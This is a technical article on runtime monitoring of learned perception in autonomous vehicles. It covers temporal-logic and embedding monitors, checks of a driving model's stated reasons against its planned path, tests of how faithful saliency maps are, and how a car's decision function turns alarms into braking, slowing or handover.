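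The monitor correctly flagged or passed about 80% of the classifier's outputs on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its usefulness depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor is right for 80% of both the correct and the incorrect outputs, the monitor catches 40 errors and raises 190 false alarms.

A signal can also help without naming any concept. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* compares a detector's features with those of a general vision model and measures the mismatch as an angle that has no meaning for a person. Rejecting suspicious images raised the share of people the detector found in the remaining ones from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. This is a strong result, although the measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the body-part rule.

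### Rules about the output over time

The monitor with which Yang and Wang caught 29 of 31 silent failures needs no access to the network's internal values. Their framework, FAME, converts a written requirement into a program that checks the detector's output as it changes. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. One of the paper's examples is

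G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0,0.1](conf > 0.8)).

G means "always", and F[0,0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the classification confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

The requirement in the experiment allowed the confidence to fall short in up to 10% of frames. A program can check this by storing whether each recent frame passed or failed. Suppose it stores the results for the last ten frames, and a pedestrian who was clearly detected disappears in glare. After one missed frame, 90% of the stored results are still passes. After the second, only 80% are, and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the example car has travelled 2.8 m since the last detection, so it can still stop in front of a pedestrian who was 20 m away.

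The decision function receives the alarm along with the rule's identifier and wording, the signals that broke it, a suggested repair and a margin. If the confidence is 0.6 and the limit is 0.8, the margin is −0.2. The program used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time and under 1 MB of memory.

The main weakness is the condition "is_ped". It limits the rule to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so the rule does not apply to a pedestrian the detector has never found. Checking the candidate boxes that the software discarded may not help, because a missed object may leave no candidate box, as *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for LiDAR detectors, points out.

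The two failures that FAME missed, in which the detector had mislabelled the pedestrians, show how hard it can be to close such a gap. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". The program can look up who is a true pedestrian in a simulator, but a car on the road doesn't have that information. A usable rule would need a substitute, such as that an object labelled as a statue must not move.

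### Rules over reference images

Some requirements are hard to express in distances and confidence scores. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to define conditions with reference images, for example of a robot gripper that is not holding an object. A pretrained network converts these images and the current camera image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar scenes. The condition holds if the distance between the current image's embedding and the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold.

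In the paper's example, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three satisfy the rule by a shrinking margin, and the fourth breaks it when the gripper takes hold of the object.

The researchers offer two ways to choose the threshold. One maximises the F1 score on labelled runs, and the other, conformal prediction, limits missed events. Conformal prediction records the largest distance at which the condition still held in each labelled run. With 99 runs and a permitted error of 5%, it uses the 95th smallest of these distances as the threshold. The monitor then has at least a 95% probability of recognising the condition whenever it holds in a new run, provided the run comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Unusual conditions, for which a monitor matters most,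 can break this assumption.

With the conformal threshold, the monitor recognised 93% of goal arrivals in a simple navigation task, up from 83%, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. In a test of only five tasks on recordings of real robot arms, the monitor reached an F1 score of 81%, compared with 39% for a small vision-language model that answered questions about the images.

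Kapoor and colleagues did not test road scenes. Comparing whole images may also work poorly for pedestrians, who can be too small in the image to change the embedding much. The researchers acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret such conditions. A person can read the rule "never near these images" without knowing why two images count as near.

### Stated reasons

Some recent driving models generate a short text along with the planned path, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined in *Drive the Thoughts* whether a mismatch between the text and the path can warn of danger. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. They ran it in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, collected 150 pairs of texts and paths, and labelled them by hand.

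They first checked whether each text was reliable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a coherent reason for it. One-third of the texts failed, and 43 of these 50 gave a wrong or unsupported description of the scene. One of them mentioned a vehicle directly ahead that was in the next lane. Of the texts about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

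For the 100 reliable texts, the researchers then labelled whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre and, separately, whether the path was safe. Seven of the 26 paths that did not match their text were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). If mismatches and danger were unrelated, a difference this large would occur in about one in 1,000 samples. The link therefore looks real, but nine unsafe paths are too few to measure its strength.

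Yu and colleagues built three monitors to detect mismatches between the text and the path. The simplest uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate both into manoeuvres from a fixed list, then checks whether they match. The second gives the text and the path's coordinates to a "judge", usually a large language model, which rates their consistency from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The third also gives the judge the path's distance from the centre of the lane, calculated from a detailed map.

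The trash-bin example shows why the map helps. Relative to the lane, the car moved from about 1 m right of the centre to 0.5 m left of it, which matches the text "nudge left". But the road curved to the right, so the planned path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading. Without the map, the path would seem to contradict the text.

The researchers tried both judge-based monitors with four judges. They also tested two monitors that ignore the text. One is the autoencoder SelfOracle, which they tested in two versions. The other is a rule that raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. A second test used 15 unsafe paths from deliberately hazardous scenes.

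| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) | Flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Judge with coordinates | 5–6 | 28–44 | 7–9 |
| Judge with lane position | 7 | 18–38 | 7–10 |
| SelfOracle | 0–3 | 3–16 | 1–2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |

The text evidently added information that the two simpler monitors lacked, but Yu and colleagues describe those monitors as basic reference points. Even the best judge raised false alarms on 20% of the safe paths. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, so at that rate a car would receive about two false alarms a second. The sample was chosen for variety, so ordinary driving might produce fewer false alarms. With one judge, requiring two mismatches in a row raised the share of mismatch alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught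 from 88% to 60%.

Speed is another obstacle. With lane positions, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds per pair, and the example car travels 52 m in that time. Jev 1.14, a model that selects a rating without generating text, took 0.10 seconds but raised the most false alarms, 38. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the fewest, 18, but the researchers could not time it because they used a service that processes requests in batches.

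The greatest difficulty is that people had removed the unreliable texts before the test. A car would have to do this itself, and Yu and colleagues have no automatic method for it. Removing these texts also excluded eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full collection. Even people found it hard to judge which texts were reliable in the hazardous scenes, where a second annotator agreed on only 13 of 19.

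The check cannot detect a perception error that affects both the path and its description. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, it may generate the text "keep the lane, the road is clear" and a path that stays in the lane. The two match, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor can still detect a path that departs from its description, even if the description does not reflect how the model actually chose the path.

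### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Needed in advance | Errors it can catch | Information for the decision function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Images labelled with conditions and detection errors; a source for the conditions in the car | Errors that are more frequent in certain conditions | The condition, such as a dark street |
| Concepts | Labelled body parts or a model such as CLIP; access to internal values | Body parts without a reported person, and persons without body parts | The contradiction and, with the body-part rule, its position |
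| Rules over time | A precise requirement; object tracking or reference images | Detections that flicker or vanish; forbidden situations | The broken rule and the margin |
| Stated reasons | A model that generates them; a lane map; a fast, accurate judge | Paths that do not match the text | The stated manoeuvre and a consistency rating |

In the example of the pedestrian in low sun, a condition rule could respond to the overexposed image, but it would respond much the same way on an empty road. Its response might therefore justify driving more slowly, but not an emergency stop. The body-part rule could give the pedestrian's position if some trace of the legs or arms remained despite the glare. If the detector had found the pedestrian earlier, FAME's rule would raise an alarm after the second missed frame. If the pedestrian had been in the glare from the start, only the condition rule and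 perhaps the body-part rule could give a warning.

FAME's rule is also the easiest of these to implement, since it requires only the detector's output and a tracker. Whether a rule violation counts as an explanation signal is debatable, but it may be enough for choosing between braking and driving on. But Yang and Wang did not compare FAME with a simpler check, such as an alarm whenever a tracked pedestrian disappears, which would probably also have caught the failure in the glare.

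## When does an explanation mislead the monitor?

When the example car's detector mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the saliency map exposed the error because most of the saliency lay outside the box. This check works only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used to reach its output. An unfaithful map can still look sensible because it may trace the outlines of objects in the image regardless of how the network used them.

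### Does the map depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, both cumulatively from the output layer back to the input and one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so the maps ought to change drastically. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

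Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

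A map that fails these tests is dangerous in a monitor. A network that can no longer recognise pedestrians could still produce a map that neatly outlines one, and the monitor would accept it.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the first test for current methods, using 565 photographs. The table shows how closely the edge patterns in the maps still matched after full randomisation, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

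| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.07 | no result |
| Plain gradients | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.87 | map uniform | 0.87 |

KernelSHAP divides the image into patches that follow its visible contours, then measures how much each patch contributes to the output. The contours therefore appear in the map whatever the network has learned. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, the method behind ThirdEye, are much more sensitive to the network's weights. But according to the paper, a method can be sensitive to the weights and still be unfaithful.

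The result also depends on how similarity is measured. For example, the four-cell maps 5 6 5 6 and 6 5 6 5 peak in different cells, yet their cosine similarity, a common measure, is 120/122, or 0.98, because all the values are positive and nearly equal. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, although their most salient tenth of patches overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

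Some researchers reply that the randomisation test can be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as a complementary check because the test has known shortcomings.

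For object detectors, the result may depend more on the network than on the saliency method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* randomised three detectors and judged the changes in the saliency maps by eye. The maps for EfficientDet-D0 turned into noise, as they should. Those for SSD changed too, but partly into drawings of edges. Faster R-CNN did worst with guided backpropagation, because a checkerboard pattern appeared in the randomised maps. The comparison used only 15 images, but it suggests that engineers should repeat the test on their own detector. Choosing a larger network is no substitute for the test, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models did not reliably give better explanations.

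In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested faithfulness more directly. They removed parts of an image, starting with the most salient, and recorded the network's confidence after each 5% was removed. If the saliency map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the confidence curve. Their network was a transformer that classified breast scans with an accuracy of only 57%.

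When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out parts of the image, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the map seemed almost worthless. When they instead excluded the same parts from the transformer's attention calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They consider the second test more reliable because blacked-out images look unlike anything the network has seen. A map's appearance was also a poor guide to how well its method scored. In a malignant example, all the methods that explain a particular class highlighted the tumour, but their average scores on the second test ranged from 0.336 to 0.447.

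The best defence of saliency maps is that some methods, Grad-CAM in particular, have repeatedly passed basic tests, and an engineer can run those tests before using a map in a car. However, passing these tests does not show that the map is right for a particular frame.

### When there is no detection to explain

Gradient methods for detectors usually produce one map per detected object, as in *ODSmoothGrad* (2023), so they give no map for a pedestrian the detector missed. D-RISE, from *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, can explain a miss if someone supplies the missed object's box, but it took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another, even on a powerful graphics card.

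A monitor could instead explain the candidate boxes that the detector discarded. Whether a useful box exists depends on at which stage the detector lost the pedestrian. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, identified five ways in which a detector can miss an object, which differ in what they leave for the monitor to explain.

| How the detector lost the pedestrian | What remains to explain |
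|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the pedestrian well enough | No suitable box |
| The network moved a good box off the pedestrian | A misplaced box |
| The network chose another object class | A box with the wrong label |
| The network classified every good box as background | Boxes with low pedestrian scores |
| The software removed a good box as a duplicate of a more confident but badly placed one | A correct box, deleted in the last step |

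The number of candidate boxes is also a problem. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues report 1,000 candidates for Faster R-CNN, which filters them in a first stage, and 163,206 for RetinaNet, which does not. RetinaNet is therefore much less likely to lack a suitable box, but a monitor would have far more boxes to judge. If the monitor mistook one background box in a million for a missed pedestrian, then at ten frames a second it would make 36 mistakes an hour with Faster R-CNN and about 5,900 with RetinaNet. Many candidates overlap, so several mistakes might merge into one alarm, but the monitor would still need to be extremely accurate.

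A tracker stores earlier detections, so it can narrow the search, but only briefly. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues used to define dangerous misses, the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At the example car's frame rate, the monitor would have a known place to examine for about 0.9 seconds.

Another approach is to judge the whole scene. *LFA* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict from the detector's internal layers whether a frame contains a missed object. The researchers label a training frame as an error if even one object has no matching detection. Some earlier monitors learned to predict the detector's average score for the frame, which can hide a single miss. The monitor in *TRIM* also uses internal values but follows them over successive frames, whereas most earlier monitors treat each frame in isolation.

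These whole-scene monitors don't need a detection, so the objection applies less to them than to a map of discarded boxes. But they avoid it largely by giving up the explanation. Their basic output is a warning that the detector may have missed something in the frame, which gives the decision function no information about where the pedestrian might be or why the detector failed.

### When the output and its explanation fail together

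Software computes an explanation from the same image and weights as the output, without the independent measurement that a LiDAR check provides. An explanation monitor is therefore exposed to common-cause failure by design.

In principle, an explanation can't add anything to the image and the weights taken together. In practice, no monitor can make full use of those, so it works with a few signals, such as confidence and brightness. Call these existing signals s and the explanation signal e. The explanation carries new information about errors if

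P(error | s, e) ≠ P(error | s)

for at least some values of e. In other words, among outputs with the same confidence and brightness, the error rate must vary with the explanation signal.

Suppose the example car's detector has reported 1,000 pedestrians with a confidence of about 0.9 in similar light, and 100 of these reports are false. For 150 of the reports, less than 60% of the saliency lies inside the box. If 60 of those 150 are false, the error rate is 40% in this group and 4.7% among the other 850. The saliency map then helps identify which reports are more likely to be false, even though their confidence scores are similar. If only 15 of the 150 are false, the error rate is 10% in both groups and the map adds nothing.

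A map can pass this test when the output leaves out something relevant, such as whether a person's legs or a shadow produced the box. This seems to explain why ThirdEye succeeded with the faulty network that missed a bend on a sunny road, where the image looked normal. An explanation can also be more useful when the monitor compares it with outside evidence. For example, a detection is suspect if the map peaks on a patch that LiDAR measures as flat road.

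*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* gives a rough idea of how much outside knowledge can help. Its monitor, which combines the detector's features with those of DINO, raised the share of people found in accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%. Three monitors that checked only whether the detector's internal features were unusual reached at most 65.5%. Training probably explains part of this difference, because only the combined monitor had learned from examples of missed people.

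The second model also received the same photograph, so both models could still fail on the same image. On six collections of unusual images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the combined monitor averaged 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best of the three simpler monitors. On sketches, it did worse than two of the simpler monitors. The paper's abstract describes the advantage on these collections as large, but these averages do not support that.

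### The right place and the wrong answer

Even a faithful saliency map can lead the monitor to miss an error. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 20 m ahead. The detector draws an accurate box but labels it "statue" with a confidence of 0.9. The values in the saliency map add up to 35, of which 32 lie inside the box. This 91% share is far above the 60% threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm.

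The decision function treats a statue as stationary, so it holds the speed at 50 km/h. One second later, the pedestrian steps into the lane. The car is 6.1 m away and needs 12 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. The map was correct, because the pedestrian's pixels did produce the label "statue".

Real detectors make errors of this kind. In *DExT*, the map for a motorcycle that the detector missed because of low confidence still clearly highlighted the tank and right throttle. The monitor could compute a second map for the class "pedestrian" and raise an alarm if that map also highlights the person. But the detector's class scores may already show, without a second map, that "pedestrian" was a close second.

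The reverse case causes false alarms. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting under a bus shelter, well clear of the lane, and the detector reports the correct class and position. People often stood under such shelters in the training images, so the shelter contributed much of the evidence. The values in the map add up to 40, and only 12 of that, or 30%, lies inside the box. The monitor therefore raises an alarm, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

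Detectors commonly use such context. The D-RISE maps show a detector relying on ski poles to find skis and on a tap to find a sink. Developers would want to know that the network relied on the bus shelter, because the network might miss a pedestrian standing elsewhere, but the alarm about this frame is still false. The monitor could count saliency in a wider area around the box, but it would then also accept more detections that came from a shadow beside a pedestrian-shaped post.

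Choosing a saliency method that concentrates on objects doesn't help. *Playing the Network Backward* compares two settings of its own method on the transformer. The standard setting put about 51% of the saliency on the object, and the setting tuned to concentrate it there put 71%. However, the tuned setting scored worse for faithfulness and changed more when the image changed slightly. The paper warns that sharper maps can leave out evidence the network used from outside the object. For the example car, that evidence could be the shadow the monitor is supposed to notice.

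### Maps that someone has altered

An attacker can change an explanation while the network's output stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues mention two earlier studies that manipulated saliency maps, and Poolpol and colleagues cite work in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the maps. An altered map could hide a perception error from the monitor, or trigger repeated false alarms that keep the car in fallback.

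An explanation monitor gives an attacker another target. The car needs protection against tampering in any case, because an attacker who can alter the camera image may also be able to deceive the detector directly. Engineers can limit the damage by letting a suspicious explanation map raise an alarm but never letting a reassuring one cancel an alarm from another check. This protects against hidden errors but causes more false alarms. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a defence from 2022 that replaces ReLU with a smoother function, which makes gradient maps harder to manipulate.

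Maps can be unstable even without an attacker. In the same paper's tests on the transformer, the measure of how strongly a map can change after a small change to the image was 1.29 for plain gradients and 0.60 for SmoothGrad, although both methods had done well in the randomisation test on that network. Ordinary camera noise could therefore look like a failure in ThirdEye's change score.

### Explanation as justification and as prediction

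Clause 9.6 of the Bureau of Indian Standards document ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 considers explanations as part of a safety argument. It calls heat maps of the internal nodes that contribute to a decision useful for understanding what caused the decision, especially when a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Developers can then check whether the explanation fits the safety requirements. But understanding the middle layers of a deep network is not enough to show that it behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

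The last row in the table of missed pedestrians shows how an accurate explanation can mislead the monitor. The network recognises the pedestrian and a map of its middle layers highlights the right pixels, but the software then deletes the correct box as a duplicate, so the car receives no detection.

According to the clause, people can also extract knowledge from a model and program it as conventional software. For example, developers might discover from saliency maps that their detector misses pedestrians in overexposed areas. They could then write a brightness check for those areas, and the monitor would no longer need saliency maps while the car is driving.

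An explanation has to be faithful if engineers use it to argue that a system is safe. A monitor can use a less faithful explanation, because its alarm score only has to rise when the output is likely to be wrong. Suppose a guided-backpropagation map shows little more than edges. In glare, the edges fade, the map's mean intensity falls, and the detector misses more pedestrians. An alarm triggered by low intensity would catch some of these misses, even though the map shows almost nothing about how the network works.

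A warning score computed from an explanation is a statistical feature, like brightness or the time of day, and engineers have to validate it as one. They have to measure missed failures and false alarms on labelled frames that they did not use to choose the threshold, recorded in the conditions where the car will drive. They should also compare the score with a plain edge filter, which might give the same warning in less time. If they retrain the detector, they have to repeat the measurements, because the link between the score and the errors may have changed. The decision function can react to the alarm, but it should not treat the highlighted area as the cause of the error.

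ThirdEye's results are evidence of this predictive kind. They would still count if its maps turned out to be unfaithful, as long as the score kept rising before failures. A faithful explanation can also fail to give a useful warning, as with the pedestrian labelled "statue". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the similar point that a method can pass the randomisation tests and still be uninformative for the task someone wants to use it for.

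## How does the decision function choose a safe action?

Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for learned perception end with a basic alarm. These studies don't investigate how the decision function should respond to it. Engineers can borrow much of the answer from decision theory, robotics and spaceflight.

### From an alarm score to an action

In the simplest case, there is one alarm score and the car can either accept the perception output or switch to its fallback. Let p be the probability that accepting the output leads to harm, C_false the cost of a needless fallback and C_miss the cost of a missed failure. If the fallback always prevents the harm, accepting has an expected cost of p × C_miss and the fallback has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The fallback is therefore cheaper when

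p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is a 1/1,001 (about 0.001) probability that the road is blocked. The example car should therefore brake even if the road is 99.8% likely to be clear. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold from the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. By the same rule, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

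Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an engineer does not need to put a monetary value on a life. But someone has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one collision, and a ratio of 1,000 means accepting about 1,000. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Braking delays the passengers whether or not a pedestrian is there. If the engineer counts this delay in both cases, the threshold changes from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000, which hardly matters. With costs of 1 and 5, however, it changes from 1/6 to 1/5.

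The costs also depend on the situation. With a truck close behind, a needless emergency stop might cost 50, which raises the threshold to 4.8%. The fallback may also come too late to prevent all the harm. If braking only reduces the cost of a collision from 1,000 to 400, it saves 600, and the threshold rises to 1/601, or 0.17%.

Ferreira and colleagues also describe research in which an obstacle detector's errors endangered a vehicle only at certain speeds and distances. Suppose the alarm score implies a 2% chance that the network has missed an object. On a busy street, where one such miss in ten might cause a collision, p is 0.2% and the car should brake. The car can continue on an empty road, where only one miss in a hundred might cause a collision and p is therefore 0.02%.

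### Why small probabilities are hard to calibrate

Alarm scores and a network's own uncertainty estimates need to be converted into probabilities, because a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of failure. An engineer can do this by grouping labelled frames with similar scores and counting the harmful failures in each group. Near a threshold of 0.001, these counts are very small. If 10 of 10,000 frames in a group are failures, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. A group of 1,000 frames without any failures is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

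Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat the frames as independent. At ten frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, perhaps in one district and one kind of weather.

Developers can collect failures faster by seeking out difficult scenes, but this makes failures much more common in the data than on the road. Elkan gives a formula that corrects the probabilities for this difference. For example, if half the frames in the data are failures and a score corresponds to a 90% probability of failure there, the same score corresponds to 0.09% on a road where one frame in 10,000 is a failure, which is just below the braking threshold. The correction assumes that failures look the same in the data and on the road, which may not be true if the developers chose the scenes for their difficulty.

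The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a similar caution that the cost formula gives the right threshold only if the model is calibrated and the dataset is representative and large enough.

Another option is to leave the score unconverted and choose its threshold by testing several on labelled drives. Elkan recommends this for classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but that usually rank cases correctly. Suppose a high threshold gives 40 false alarms and 2 missed failures, a medium one gives 900 and 1, and a low one gives 5,000 and none. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed failure as 1,000, the totals are 2,040, 1,900 and 5,000, so the medium threshold has the lowest total. But if the medium threshold had missed the failure in just one more frame, its total would be 2,900 and the high threshold would be the better choice.

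### Combining several monitors

Several monitors can cover different failures, but the decision function then needs a rule for combining their alarms. Ferreira and colleagues describe one system that combines an autoencoder with a check on whether detections move plausibly, and another that uses four monitors for an aircraft taxiing on the ground. They consider combinations promising but say the best one is still difficult to find.

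Suppose the example car has three monitors whose errors are independent. In frames with a harmful failure, a LiDAR check raises an alarm 90% of the time, a tracking rule 60% and a saliency score 50%. In good frames, they raise false alarms 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the time.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms, share of good frames | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR check alone | 90% | 0.1% | 36 |
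| Any alarm | 98% | 6% | about 2,200 |
| Majority (at least two alarms) | 75% | 0.06% | 20 |
| Weighted: LiDAR, or both others | 93% | 0.15% | 54 |

The majority rule catches fewer failures than the LiDAR check alone, because the two weaker monitors can outvote it. The weighted rule avoids this by giving the LiDAR check two points and the others one each, and requiring two points for an alarm.

A probabilistic rule calculates the weights from the measured rates. It starts with the odds of a failure, here assumed to be 1 to 10,000. If a monitor raises an alarm, the rule multiplies these odds by the monitor's alarm rate in failures divided by its alarm rate in good frames. For the LiDAR check, this ratio is 90% / 0.1%, or 900. If the LiDAR check is silent, the rule multiplies the odds by 10% / 99.9%, or about 0.1.

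| Monitors raising an alarm | Probability of a harmful failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0002% |
| Saliency score only | 0.004% |
| Tracking rule only | 0.03% |
| Tracking rule and saliency score | 0.6% |
| LiDAR check only | 1.9% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, the car brakes in the last two cases and whenever the LiDAR check and another monitor both raise an alarm. The weighted rule produces the same behaviour, but the probabilistic rule also adapts when the losses assigned to outcomes change. In this example, the saliency score alone never justifies braking, but it raises the share of failures caught from 90% to 93% because it can confirm an alarm from the tracking rule. It also adds 18 false alarms an hour.

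This gain depends on the monitors being independent. If glare triggers both the tracking rule and the saliency score, multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence twice. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, which multiply probabilities like this, usually give estimates that are too close to 0 or 1. If the saliency score always raises an alarm when the tracking rule does, its alarm adds no evidence, and the true probability is about 0.06%, not 0.6%. The car would then brake even though the true probability is below the intended threshold. Engineers can avoid this by measuring how often failures occur for each combination of alarms, although some combinations will be rare.

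### Waiting for more frames

An engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms before the car reacts. At ten frames a second, waiting for three consecutive alarms delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds after the first alarm, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. A more tolerant filter requires alarms in two of the last three frames, so one frame without an alarm does not restart the count.

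The table compares these filters for a monitor that raises an alarm in 80% of frames with a failure and 1% of good frames. In the last column, the overall share of false alarms is the same, but each one has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. A continuous series of alarms counts as one.

| Filter | Failures caught within five frames | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, correlated frames |
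|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | more than 99.9% | about 360 | 72 |
| Two of the last three | 98% | 7 | 58 |
| Three in a row | 72% | 0.04 | 46 |

If the frames are independent, requiring three in a row reduces false alarms to about one in 28 hours of driving. If the frames are correlated, it removes only about a third of the false alarms. Correlation is more realistic because false alarms, like misses, tend to come in runs, for instance on a wet road. The filter is most useful against brief disturbances, such as noise in a single image.

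The car can also brake gently while it waits for more alarms. If it brakes at 2 m/s² after the first alarm and fully after the third, it stops about 0.7 m earlier than if it had held its speed until the third. If the second and third alarms never come, the passengers barely notice the gentle braking.

### Degrees of response

Gentle braking is one of several responses between accepting an output and stopping, and adding such a response changes the cost calculation. Suppose slowing down costs 0.1 when it is needless and halves the expected harm of a failure, while a full stop costs 1 and prevents the harm completely. Slowing down then has the lowest expected cost for failure probabilities from 0.02% to 0.18%, and stopping has the lowest above that. An alarm from the tracking rule alone, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.03%, now makes the car slow down, whereas it would have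 had no effect if the only choices were accepting and stopping.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on learned models, recommends matching the response to how much physical margin remains and how severe the harm could be. Engineers can organise these responses as a state machine, a list of modes with fixed conditions for moving between them. The following design for the example car is an illustration with assumed times and speeds.

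| Mode | The car enters it when | What the car does | The car leaves it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Its self-checks pass | Follows the perception output | A monitor raises an alarm |
| Wider margins | A weak monitor raises one alarm | Keeps a longer gap and delays lane changes | No alarm occurs for 2 seconds |
| Slow | The risk exceeds 0.02% | Drives at no more than 30 km/h | The risk stays below 0.01% for 5 seconds |
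| Other sensor | The camera is unreliable but the LiDAR works | Avoids everything the LiDAR detects, at reduced speed | Camera and LiDAR agree for 10 seconds |
| Handover | It will soon leave its operational design domain | Asks the driver to take over and continues slowly | The driver confirms |
| Stop | The risk exceeds 0.18%, or the driver does not respond | Brakes, or drives to the roadside if it safely can | The cause has gone and the path is clear |

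The car may skip modes on the way to a stop, but it returns to normal driving one step at a time. The lower threshold for leaving the slow mode is meant to prevent rapid switching between modes, as the pendulum's two thresholds did between controllers. Slowing to 30 km/h reduces the braking distance from 12 m to 4.3 m, so the car has more time to deal with a missed pedestrian.

A short period without alarms doesn't prove that the cause has gone, since the sun may only have disappeared behind a building. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that a machine restore the conditions for normal operation before it resumes, for example by observing the scene again or recalibrating a sensor. It also recommends limiting repeated automatic attempts to resume. The example car might require a person's approval after three stops in ten minutes.

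Handing control to a person needs as much preparation as stopping. According to the survey, the system should communicate its current state, the hazard, the task in progress, its limitations, the available actions and the time left. The system should also record when it transferred control and whether the person accepted it. Otherwise the driver and the car may each rely on the other to brake.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest another response, which is to make the perception output less specific. If a network can't distinguish a car from a truck, the software can report a "vehicle". Similarly, the example car could treat a doubtful "statue" as an object that might move, and slow down before the object enters the lane.

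### The time budget

Detection, decision and reaction have to finish while the safe state is still reachable. The pedestrian is 20 m ahead and the car needs 12 m to brake, which leaves about 8 m, or 0.57 seconds at 50 km/h. The earlier calculations left out computing time and the time the brakes need to build up pressure, and plausible values for these use up most of the margin.

| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
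|---|---|---|
| Capture the image and compute the first alarm | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Wait for two more alarms | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Select the action | 0.01 s | 0.1 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Total | 0.51 s | 7.1 m |

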